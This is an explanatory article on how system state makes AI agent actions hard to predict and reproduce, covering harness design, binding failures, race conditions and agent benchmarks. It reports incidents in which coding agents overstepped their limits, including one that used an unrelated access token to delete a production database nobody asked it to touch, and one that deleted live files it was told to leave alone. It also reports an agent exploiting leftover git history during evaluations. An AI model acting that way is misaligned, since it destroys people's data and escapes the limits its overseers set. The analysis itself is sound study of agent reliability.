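# State dependence and reproducibility of AI agent actions in computer environments

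## How a software agent acts, and what counts as the state of its system

A software agent is a language model that operates a computer by issuing commands. The model receives a description of part of the machine, issues a command, receives the result, and continues until it returns a closing message instead of a command. Such agents write and test code in a terminal, fill in forms in a browser, and change records in online services. The same command can do different things on two machines, or on one machine on different days. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on the state of the machine as well as on the model, which makes a run hard to repeat and a record of it easy to misread.

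### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, controls what input the model receives, which tools it may call, how results come back to it and when the run may stop, according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which an engineering series from the software company LangChain popularized early in 2026.

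Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions for an agent harness that are each necessary and together sufficient: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for perceiving and altering an environment; active management of the model's input; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without the loop, for instance, the system answers once and stops. In an older use of the word, an *evaluation harness* runs a system against standard tasks and grades it from outside, whereas Macedo's agent harness acts while the task is under way.

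A short terminal task in Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation shows the loop. The tool lets the AI company's Claude models request commands in Bash, a common Unix shell (the program that interprets typed commands). A user asks the agent to install `requests`, a Python library for fetching data from the web, then write and run a small script that fetches a joke from an online service.

In the first turn, the harness sends the model the user's request and a definition of the tool. The model returns a structured message that names a command, `pip install requests`. Nothing on the machine has changed yet. The harness then passes the command to a Bash process that it keeps open, and Python's installer fetches the library. The harness sends the printed output back to the model.

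For the second turn, the model has the request, its first command and that command's output. It returns a command that writes a few lines of Python into a file called `fetch_joke.py`. Such a command prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model gets an empty result even though the machine now has a new file.

The third command is `python fetch_joke.py`. The script fetches a random joke from the joke service and prints it. The harness adds the text to the history, and the model replies to the user instead of issuing another command. The third command needed the library from the first turn, the file from the second, and a remote service that neither the user nor the agent controls.

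*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex appends each tool result to the prompt, so the new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the old one. The model has no memory of the machine between calls and works from the text that the harness supplies each time. Because a model accepts only a limited amount of input, Codex replaces a conversation that passes a certain length with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step called compaction.

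Browser agents run the same loop on web pages. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they observe a page's underlying structure, a screenshot or both, and that their actions include clicks, keystrokes and scripts.

### Notation

Let s_t be the state of the system at step t. Three equations describe a run:

- **o_t = O(s_t).** The observation o_t is what the harness shows the model of the state. In a terminal, the text that the last command printed counts as part of the state which that command left behind.
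- **a_t = π(h_t, z_t).** The action a_t depends on h_t, the history shown to the model up to that step, and on z_t, the randomness of the model's computation. The function π, or *policy*, stands for the model.
- **s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t, w_t).** The next state depends on the current state, the action, and w_t, which stands for events that the agent did not cause.

Jiang and colleagues use the first equation. The other two rearrange the standard partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts on an incomplete view of a state that changes as it acts. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) write that model in terms of probabilities. The action is a random draw that depends on the history, and the next state is a random draw that depends on the current state and the action. The two equations here describe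 the same process but put the randomness into separate terms, z_t and w_t, so that each source of variation has a name.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that succeeds with 90 percent probability. With 10 percent probability, the lights stay on because of network latency or a system error. In the notation above, T is a fixed rule, and w_t varies according to whether the network delivers the command. The boundary between s_t and w_t is partly a matter of convention. For example, a timer already running on a web page belongs to s_t, but the exact moment it fires, relative to the agent's click, can go into w_t.

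The policy takes the history h_t as its input because the model has no direct access to s_t, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of an agent. But the history may not contain everything the model saw earlier. In mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal coding agent, every step appends to the list of messages, so the model's input is the same as the *trajectory* (the time-ordered record of observations, actions and results). In Codex, the model's input differs from the trajectory after a compaction.

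Papers also differ in what they call the state. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses "state", written s, for the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the message history. This text corresponds to h_t here and does not include the state of the machine.

### Three ways for two runs to differ

Suppose that one agent, with model and harness unchanged, carries out the joke task twice. If the starting states are identical, the first observations are identical, and so are the first histories. Add the same z_0 and the model issues the same first command. Add the same w_0 and the machine arrives at the same s_1. The argument repeats at every step, so the two runs can only part ways if z differs somewhere, if s_0 differed, or if w differs somewhere. (If somebody has swapped the model or edited the harness in between, the comparison is between two agents and the argument does not apply.)

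If z differs between two runs, the model responded differently to the same history. For example, it might run the Python code directly from the command line in one run and write a file first in the other.

Differences in s_0 can be mundane. For example, `requests` may already be installed, leaving the installer with nothing to do. But differences can also distort results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of saved changes to a code project) left by earlier attempts. Those later attempts started from a different state than the first one.

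Differences in w come from outside the run. For example, the joke service can return a different joke or go down. Li and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which several candidate runs share one live workspace. If one run deletes an item that the others were about to read, they can no longer read it. For those runs the deletion is an outside event, even though a copy of the same agent caused it.

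Seeing that two runs took different actions is not enough to sort them under these headings, because once two runs separate, everything afterward may differ too. If the joke service fails in one run and the model tries again, the actions diverge at that step, but the cause was w. Only the earliest difference identifies the source, and it may not be visible. Two starting states can produce the same first observation and still differ in a file that no command touches until step ten. An investigator who sees identical histories up to step nine and different results at step ten could easily blame chance or outside interference for a difference that was there from the beginning.

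### The layers of system state

*System state* means everything in the environment that can affect what an action does.

The shell's state includes its working directory, open files, default permissions for new files, variables, functions and options, according to the *Command Execution Environment* section of the *Bash Reference Manual*. The working directory mattered in the joke task because `fetch_joke.py` names a file relative to it. Commands that a shell executes inherit its environment variables, which are name-value pairs, according to the same manual. Most commands cannot change the shell's own environment. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, published by The Open Group, allows this only for commands whose descriptions explicitly provide for it, such as `cd`, which changes the working directory. Running `cd` inside parentheses has no lasting effect, because the shell then runs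 it in a duplicate environment.

The state also includes the attributes of each running program. In an earlier edition of The Open Group's standard, these include user and group IDs and a root directory, which help determine which files a command can read or alter. The contents of the disk are part of the state too, including documents, settings, installed packages and files left by earlier work. So are other running processes, the clock, and free memory and disk space, though people tend to overlook these until something fails.

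The outermost layer lies on other people's computers. In the joke task, it consisted of the source of the Python package and the joke service. For an agent working inside a company, it may be very large. Li and colleagues give the example of a digital workspace whose state includes the contents of millions of files, service configurations and system logs, which is far too much to fit in a model's input even if access rules allowed it.

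How long the innermost layer survives depends on the harness, so the same model can issue the same commands under different harnesses and get different results. Suppose an agent runs `cd /tmp` and then, as a separate action, `pwd`, which prints the working directory. Anthropic's Bash tool keeps a single shell process alive between commands, so `pwd` prints `/tmp`. Restarting that process discards the working directory, environment variables and running processes, but files already on disk remain. mini-SWE-agent starts every action independently, so `pwd` prints the directory where the agent began. According to the April 2026 version of the tools reference for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a change of directory carries over only within permitted directories. Otherwise, the harness resets the directory and adds a notice to the result. Environment variables do not carry over at all.

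### What stays hidden, and from whom

*Hidden state* is the part of the system state missing from the agent's observation or from the record of the run. The two can omit different things. The model receives only what O passes on, which is a small part of s_t. After the second turn of the joke task, the observation was empty, although the machine had a new file, a particular version of Python and some amount of free disk space. A harness can give the model some of this missing information in advance. According to Bolin, Codex starts by giving the model its working directory and shell, the folders it may write to and whether it has network access.

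An auditor who reads the log afterwards can miss different information. Anthropic's sample code for developers includes one function that cuts a command's output to 100 lines before the model receives it, and another that writes only the first 200 characters of output to the audit log. If a developer uses both, a warning 3,000 characters into the output, but within the first 100 lines, reaches the model and may well change its next action. The log will include that action but not the warning.

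Fuller records also have limits. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file, and before it edits code it copies the affected files so that a user can undo the change. Those copies are a *snapshot* of a few files and leave out most of the machine and all of the remote services. Even a complete transcript doesn't establish what happened in the environment. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying "Your flight has been booked". Someone would have to check the airline's database to confirm that the reservation exists.

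### Deterministic and reproducible

A process is *deterministic* if it gives the same result whenever all its inputs, including hidden ones, are the same. A run is *reproducible* if someone can repeat it closely enough to meet a stated standard of sameness. Either property can occur without the other, though people often treat them as one.

Deleting a record from a company's live workspace can be deterministic, meaning that the same workspace and permissions always lead to the same deletion. But nobody can repeat the run without copying or resetting the workspace, because the record is gone and other people have kept working in the meantime. Li and colleagues argue that copying or resetting the workspace is often impossible.

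For the opposite case, suppose the joke service picks its jokes with a hardware noise source, so that no computer's state determines the choice. The process is then not deterministic, but anyone with a working connection can reproduce the run if the standard is that the script runs and prints some joke. If the standard is that it prints the same joke, the run is not reproducible, even though the process is the same.

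Because z_t and w_t are written as inputs, π and T are deterministic by construction, but this does not establish whether anyone can supply the same z_t twice. When engineers call a model nondeterministic, they usually mean that the prompt and the settings they control do not fix its output. Shah notes that models on shared commercial servers give varying outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the choice of words, whereas a model that ran alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. For the hosted models, Shah reports how often the replayed actions match and does not claim that the whole run is reproducible.

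Developers, auditors and safety assessors need different standards of sameness. A developer whose agent has issued a refund it should have refused wants to find the step that caused the error, and so needs to re-run the steps around it closely enough to see when the error recurs and when it doesn't. An auditor wants to establish what the agent did on one particular occasion. The system has changed since then, so an accurate record may matter more than a second run. Safety assessors want to predict how the agent will behave in future. They test it from a limited set of starting states and need to know how far the results hold for the states it will meet in use.

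## Why the same command can have different outcomes

On a Unix-like system, the effect of the command `mv report.txt archive` depends on what `archive` refers to when the command runs. If `archive` is a directory, the file moves into it and becomes `archive/report.txt`. If nothing has that name, `mv` renames the file to `archive`. If a file called `archive` already exists, the report replaces it and the old contents are lost. Running the command a second time normally fails in all three cases, because the working directory no longer contains `report.txt`.

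The `mv` command usually prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent that accidentally overwrites last year's archive while trying to file a report gets the same empty output as an agent that files it correctly.

### Binding

The *binding* of an action is the concrete object or value the action refers to in a given state. Jiang and colleagues write it as Bind(a, s), for an action a and a state s. They define it for the elements and values on a web page, but the definition applies equally well to a terminal.

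The outcome of `mv report.txt archive` depends on what `archive` is when the command runs. If `archive` is a directory, the command moves `report.txt` into it. If the name is unused, the command renames `report.txt` to `archive` in the working directory. If `archive` is an existing file, `report.txt` takes its name and the old file is lost.

A command can also have the same binding in two states but different effects. For example, if the agent lacks permission to write to the `archive` directory, the command still refers to that directory, but the move fails. Bind identifies what an action refers to, and the transition rule T determines the action's effect.

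A *precondition* is something that must be true of the state for an action to have its intended effect. Filing the report requires that `report.txt` exists, that `archive` is a directory, and that the directory doesn't already hold a `report.txt` that somebody wants to keep. A carefully written command can make the system check some of these preconditions. On Linux, `mv report.txt archive/`, with a slash at the end, gives an error if `archive` is not a directory, but it still replaces an existing `archive/report.txt` without warning.

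### How state enters an effect

Most commands refer to things by name, and the system looks up each name when the command runs. `rm -r build` deletes the folder called `build` in the current working directory. `python fetch_joke.py` starts the first program called `python` in the search path, a list of directories that the shell tries in order. If a machine has two copies of Python, that order can decide whether the script finds the `requests` library. If `current` is a link to another folder, `cat current/settings.json` may print a different file after somebody redirects the link. `ssh db` connects to whichever machine the network's name service or a local settings file lists as `db`. Jiang and colleagues point out that a pathname is not a stable reference to a particular file, because anyone who can rename directories or replace a file with a link can change where the path leads.

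A command's outcome can also depend on the value of a variable. `rm -rf "$target"` deletes whatever path `target` holds. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Tom's Hardware reports a case from the developer Sebastien Guillemot. Claude was testing whether a cleanup script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including his home directory. The test correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the step that tidied up after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory.

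A command's target can also be dropped before the command reaches the program that runs it. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user describes a command that should have deleted a small temporary folder but seems to have deleted the whole workspace. The user suspects that the folder's name was lost as the command passed from one shell to another, which left the workspace as the target. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, which suggests a large deletion but isn't evidence of how the name was lost.

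A command's target can depend on the current settings and credentials. For example, `kubectl delete deployment web` removes a program called `web` from whichever cluster of machines the current settings specify, and another command may have changed those settings an hour earlier. Similarly, `gh repo list` lists the code repositories of whichever GitHub account is logged in. More often, credentials determine whether a service accepts a request at all.

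A command's outcome can depend on stored data. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft'` removes every matching row from a database table, which may be three rows on a test system and thirty thousand on a live one. Similarly, `pip install requests` normally fetches the newest suitable version in the package index that day.

**Clocks and expiry.** `find logs -mtime +30 -delete` deletes files last modified more than thirty days ago. The same command may delete more files tomorrow, even if nobody touches the folder in the meantime. Steps on a website can also expire. Jiang and colleagues give the example of one-time codes, which work only briefly, and note that a page can look much the same after the next step has stopped being valid.

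A command's outcome can depend on what other processes are doing. For example, `python -m http.server 8000` starts a small web server on port 8000, a numbered address for network traffic on the machine. The command fails if another process already occupies that port. That process may be a server the agent started many steps earlier and never stopped. Other processes can also change files between the agent's commands, including while the model is choosing the next one.

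A command that uses random numbers can produce different output each time it runs. For example, `shuf -n 1 names.txt` prints a random line from a file. Most programs get their random numbers from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. Each draw moves the generator one place along the sequence. The generator's position is therefore part of the system state, but it is easy to leave out when saving a copy of that state.

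Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured how often restored runs differed from the original on a benchmark with simulated tools that fail at random. They continued from each of 24 saved states, using a fixed rule instead of a model to choose actions, and compared each continuation with the original live run. Although the snapshots were identical to the byte and the processes had the same seeds, the continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had not captured the random number generator's position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored it, all 24 matched. The final grades never differed, because the rule retried failed calls, so comparing only the grades would not have revealed the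 problem.

### Repeating, reordering and undoing

Three properties of actions matter when an agent decides whether to resend a request that got no reply, what order to do its tasks in, or whether to go back after a mistake. Let T(s, a) be the state that action a produces from state s, ignoring outside events.

- **Idempotent:** a is idempotent in s if T(T(s, a), a) = T(s, a). Carrying it out again changes nothing further.
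- **Commutative:** a and b commute in s if T(T(s, a), b) = T(T(s, b), a). The order makes no difference.
- **Reversible:** a is reversible in s if some available action or series of actions leads from T(s, a) back to s.

Like reproducibility, "the same state" has to be defined, because almost every command changes a timestamp somewhere. In the table, two states count as the same if their files have the same names and contents, even if timestamps or printed messages differ.

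| Command | Idempotent? | A command it may not commute with | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir -p archive` | Yes | `mv report.txt archive` | Yes, while the new directory is empty |
| `mv report.txt archive` | Yes, though the second run gives an error | `mkdir -p archive` | Yes, unless it replaced a file |
| `cp -r src dst` | Not if `dst` is missing at the start | `rm -r src` | Yes, unless it replaced files |
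| `echo done >> log.txt` | No, it adds a line each time | `cp log.txt backup.txt` | Yes, by removing the line |
| `rm -f notes.txt` | Yes | `cp notes.txt backup.txt` | Only if a copy exists elsewhere |

The effect of `cp -r src dst` depends on whether `dst` already exists. If it doesn't, the first run creates it as a copy of `src`. Because `dst` now exists, the second run puts another copy inside it, at `dst/src`. A third run only overwrites that inner copy with the same contents, so the command is idempotent after the second run but not from the original state.

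The first two rows of the table show why order matters. Suppose `archive` doesn't exist yet. If `mkdir -p archive` runs first, `mv` puts the report inside the new directory. If `mv` runs first, it renames the report to `archive`, and `mkdir` then fails because a file already has that name. If the directory already exists, `mkdir -p` does nothing and both orders give the same result.

Retrying an idempotent command can still cause damage, because idempotence guarantees the same result only if nothing else happens between the two runs. For example, `rm -f notes.txt` is idempotent, but if a colleague saves a new `notes.txt` after the first run, the second run deletes it. Retrying a payment or refund is riskier still, because the service may have carried out the first request and failed only to deliver its reply. Some payment services let the client attach a unique key to each request so that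 the service can recognize and ignore a repeat.

Undoing a command requires knowing which outcome it had. After `mv report.txt archive`, the reverse command is `mv archive/report.txt .` if the file moved into a directory, and `mv archive report.txt` if it was renamed. If the report replaced another file, the second command restores the report but not the file it replaced. Since `mv` printed nothing, the agent would have to inspect the directory to find out what happened. Even that may not be enough, because a file called `archive` could result from either a harmless rename or an overwrite.

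### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers relied on, according to *Railway API* in the AI Incident Database. Both main accounts come from parties with a stake in the dispute. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor, which makes the agent, and Railway, which hosted the database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts give the same text for the command that deleted the data.

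According to Crane, the agent (Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a one-line request with the instruction `volumeDelete` and the ID of the volume, which held the production data.

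Here the agent made a wrong assumption about the volume, which is a different kind of binding failure from the one with `archive`. A volume ID doesn't depend on the working directory or the search path, and nothing in either account suggests that this ID came to refer to a different volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is not a record of how it chose the command. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the ID.

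The state of the system explains why the request destroyed live data. If the volume had served only staging, PocketOS would have lost only a test database from the same guess. Permissions explain why the request went through, since a token limited to staging would have produced an error message. Neither explains why the agent issued a deletion that nobody had asked for, without first looking up what the volume was for. The unverified guess is the best available explanation for that, but the evidence for it is largely the agent's own account.

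Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. This one covered the whole account. The narrower tokens he describes limit where a token works, not which operations it permits, so Crane's complaint that a token for managing domains could also delete storage seems to stand. (Abdelwahab also mentions finer permissions, but for outside applications that log in on a user's behalf.)

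They also differ on whether the deletion was reversible. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted with it, and that the most recent copy he could restore was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. PocketOS and its agent therefore needed Railway to reverse the deletion.

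The outcome also depended on how the volume was deleted. Until that week, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while a `volumeDelete` request took effect at once and had no undo option. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, but it does not cover every way of losing the same data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted tables from inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that the two scenarios were very different, because Railway's safeguards apply when somebody deletes the volume itself.

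Mistaking one volume for another isn't unique to agents, either. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer used the same request to delete one of two volumes attached at the same path, and chose the one with the production data. The customer's post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), doesn't mention an agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

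### The Windows junctions

The evidence for the other incident is weaker because it comes from one developer's Reddit post of September 2026, since deleted, which news sites summarized. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data, and to work on copies, leaving the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last involved replacing an old test copy of the project with a fresh one.

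The old test copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that redirect to another folder on the same computer. These junctions led back to the live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. According to *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz, 7,332 of the deleted files belonged to the test copy and the other 48,218 were live.

The binding failure here is similar to the one in the `archive` example. All the paths the script deleted began in the test folder, so they looked like paths to test files, but because of the junctions, many of them referred to files elsewhere. The same script would probably have been harmless in a test folder without junctions.

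The agent had apparently considered the danger of redirected paths. The Czech report says the agent wrote a Python script meant to avoid following symbolic links, which also redirect paths in Windows. A junction is not a symbolic link, so a check for symbolic links can miss it. The agent could have found the error by printing the real location of each file before deleting anything.

Permissions also affected the outcome. The deletions succeeded, so the script must have had permission to delete live files. The developer's instruction to leave those files alone was text in the model's input, and it did not stop a script that was already running. The project's local history was also lost. Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but their stored contents were gone. This saved copy was kept where the same deletion could reach it, and Crane believed the same was true of his backups.

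### An agent's own actions as later state

An agent's earlier commands also change the state in which its later ones run. If `mv` renames the report to `archive` at step three, `mkdir archive` fails at step nine, even though it would have worked at the start. An agent that checks only the command at step nine will find nothing wrong with it.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung et al., 2026) measured this effect in software repair. It used 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains. The bugs in a chain come from one project and involve overlapping code. In the reset condition, the agent starts each bug from code that already contains the reference fixes for the earlier bugs. In the sequential condition, it starts from the code left by its own earlier fixes, whether or not they worked. In both conditions, the model starts a new conversation for each bug, so it can see the current code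 but not its earlier conversations.

Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the model's input, the agents solved 58.9 percent of the bugs in the reset condition and 36.5 percent in the sequential one. The rate was lower in the sequential condition in all 21 combinations. The code in the reset condition contained correct fixes for earlier bugs rather than being untouched, so the gap measures how much the solve rate drops when agents build on their own work instead of the reference solution.

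Later bugs do not appear to be harder in themselves, and the third bugs were, if anything, easier for an agent that started from the reference fixes. On the first bug of a chain, where the starting code is the same in both conditions, GPT-5.5 solved 61.2 percent after a reset and 62.5 percent in sequence. On the third bug, it solved 75.9 percent after a reset but only 28.2 percent in sequence.

In the damage that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, edits that the agent had failed to make outnumbered excessive edits by about nine to one. In one chain from the project MONAI, the reference fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. The agent then edited the right file correctly for a later bug, but a test failed because the code still lacked the rest of the reference fix. Excessive edits can also cause later failures. In a chain from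 the project amaranth, the agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug. The next bug involved two of them, and all eight of its tests failed.

Jin and colleagues attribute 318 of 663 later failures, or 48 percent, to inherited state, because the same model solved the same bug after a reset. This count is less certain than the averages, because a model can solve a bug on one attempt and fail on the next from an identical state, through z alone. Some of the 318 may therefore be ordinary variation in the model's choices. The researchers also kept only chains in which another model had solved more than half the bugs from the reset states, which may widen the gap a little. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests check for requirements missing from the bug reports, so an agent could not always have known what a later bug would need. These effects do not look large enough to explain a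 difference of more than 40 points on the third bug.

*SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of successive package upgrades, also finds that agents have trouble building on their own changes. Nine agent configurations completed 44.8 percent of its tasks on average, but that average alone doesn't distinguish failures caused by an agent's earlier mistakes from failures caused by difficult upgrades.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they keep their conversation from the earlier bugs, which records how they changed the code. The average rose only from 36.5 to 36.9 percent. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2 to 46.8 percent, but the record did little to help the other models.

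## When the state changes between looking and acting

Even if an agent inspects the system before every command, the state can change before the command runs. Suppose an agent lists the working directory, finds that `archive` is a directory, and then issues `mv report.txt archive`. Between the two commands, a backup script replaces the directory with a file of the same name. The `mv` command then overwrites the backup with the report, even though the agent checked the right precondition and the result was accurate at the time.

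Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, classifies it as a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on the order in which independent processes act.

### From files to agents

In the classic case, a Unix program runs with more privileges than the user who started it. Before opening a file for that user, the program calls `access` to check whether the user may read it. If so, the program calls `open` with the same pathname. The system looks up the pathname separately for each call, so an attacker who replaces the file with a link between the two calls can make the program open a file that the user has no right to read. The mistake is easy to make. In a comment on SEI CERT's *FIO45-C. Avoid TOCTOU race conditions while accessing files*, a rule for C programmers, Martin Sebor points out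 that one of the rule's own examples leaves a similar gap between checking a file and using it.

For an agent, the observation is the check and the action is the use. Jiang and colleagues write s_c for the state when the agent observes a web page and s_u for the state when its action reaches the page. A fault occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something else. The second condition implies the first, because the binding depends only on the action and the state. But live pages constantly change in ways that don't affect the action.

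The equations given earlier assume that the agent acts on the same state it observed, s_t, so they ignore the time the model takes to choose an action. Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. Meanwhile, the page keeps running scripts and loading advertisements, and browsers have no standard way for an agent to freeze it. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and partly covers the area where a reader would click to continue.

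Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured the effect of this delay by giving agents the same small tasks on a screen that waited for them and on one that did not. One task was to click a notification before it vanished after 4 seconds. An agent running the model Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds, so it failed every trial when the screen didn't wait, though it succeeded in every trial when the screen did. Another task was to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second. The agent met the deadline this time, but it clicked where the balloon had been, and its success rate again fell from 100 percent to zero. Agents had to pass the waiting version before entering the timed tests, so an inability to do the tasks doesn't explain the failures.

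### Does a changed price count?

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and decides to click the purchase button. By the time it clicks, the price is $700, but the button hasn't moved. If Bind returns only the page element, the click refers to the same button in both states, which satisfies the condition even though the user has paid more than the $600 limit.

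Jiang and colleagues count this case because their binding can be a value as well as an element. The action then has to mean something like "buy at the displayed price", so that its value changes from 500 to 700. But a rise from $500 to $550 is then also a fault, even though the user would be content with the purchase. Expired codes fit the condition less well, because a one-time login code is the same value in the same box before and after it expires. The only change is that the server no longer accepts it.

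A test based on preconditions handles all of these cases. A fault occurs when the action's preconditions held in s_c but no longer hold in s_u. A price of $550 passes, while a price of $700 and an expired code both fail. A displaced button also fails if the preconditions require the click to land on the intended button. However, somebody has to state the preconditions, whereas software can detect a changed element without any information about what the user wants.

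Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*. They use *version conflict* for any change to the version of something the agent has read. It is also a *decision conflict* if it removes the justification for the pending action. In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already issued the refund.

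### Browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on DynWeb, their set of web tasks in which something relevant changes while the agent is deciding. Nine cases use constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule, and five use real websites.

| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
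| Data | A ticket price rises past the user's limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A login code expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Each agent passed either all the cases of a given kind or none of them. Seven agents failed all fourteen cases, while Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed the five layout cases and failed the other nine.

Those three agents select elements through the page's structure instead of clicking at screen coordinates. If a pop-up covers the link, a click at the old coordinates lands on the pop-up, but a command addressed to the link still reaches it. If the link is gone, the command usually fails, which is safer than clicking something else. How an agent reads the page seems to matter less than how it acts, since Midscene reads the page's structure but acts through coordinates, and it failed every layout case. Selecting elements does not protect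 against an expired code or a changed price, because the code is still invalid and the purchase button is the same element at $500 and at $700.

The results are so uniform partly because of how the tests work. In one real-world case, the agent had to report Apple's current share price from Yahoo Finance, and it failed if the price on the page had changed by the time it answered. The quote changes every few seconds during trading hours, so almost any system that takes several seconds to answer would fail. DynWeb is good evidence that these agents have no protection when a relevant change happens between looking and acting, but it does not measure how often that happens in ordinary browsing.

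*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) comes closer to giving a frequency. It attributes 26.3 percent of the failures it examined to tools that gave the agent evidence about the interface that was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. But that figure includes evidence that was wrong from the start. For example, one tool in the desktop agent Clevrr-Computer always reports a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

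### Gaps between tool calls

The gap can also span several steps, as when an agent reads a calendar with one tool call and books a meeting with a later one. To study this, Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They removed the tasks about planted malicious instructions and those with only one tool call, which left 66. They labelled 56 of these by hand as potentially vulnerable, because a later call assumes that something an earlier call read is unchanged. The label does not mean that a fault occurred.

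They tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring for risky pairs of tool calls.** The monitor detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans.
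- **Fusing risky pairs into one tool**, so that the second call follows the first without another model step. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent looks low, given that hand labelling had found 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. It may count only the cases the monitor flagged, since 14 percent of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12 percent of the 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs. In any case, the drop is only two or three tasks, so the shorter gap is the more convincing result.

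There is still little research on these faults. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the security of agent execution, of which only *Mind the Gap* and the DynWeb study were mainly about TOCTOU. Rashidi finds the same weakness in permissions that stay valid after the subtask they were meant for has ended, and suggests checking again immediately before use.

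### Checking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues built a guard of this kind for browser agents, called pre-execution validation. It works as follows:

1. When the agent observes the page, the harness turns on two monitoring functions built into the browser.
2. While the model chooses an action, these functions record added or removed elements, altered text, altered attributes such as whether a button is disabled, and changes in element size. They ignore some purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.
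3. Just before carrying out the action, the harness looks at the record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the harness cancels it and alerts the user.

They added this guard to one agent, OpenAI's sample computer-use application, which had failed all fourteen DynWeb cases. In ten runs of each case, the guard let no fault through and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the model in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

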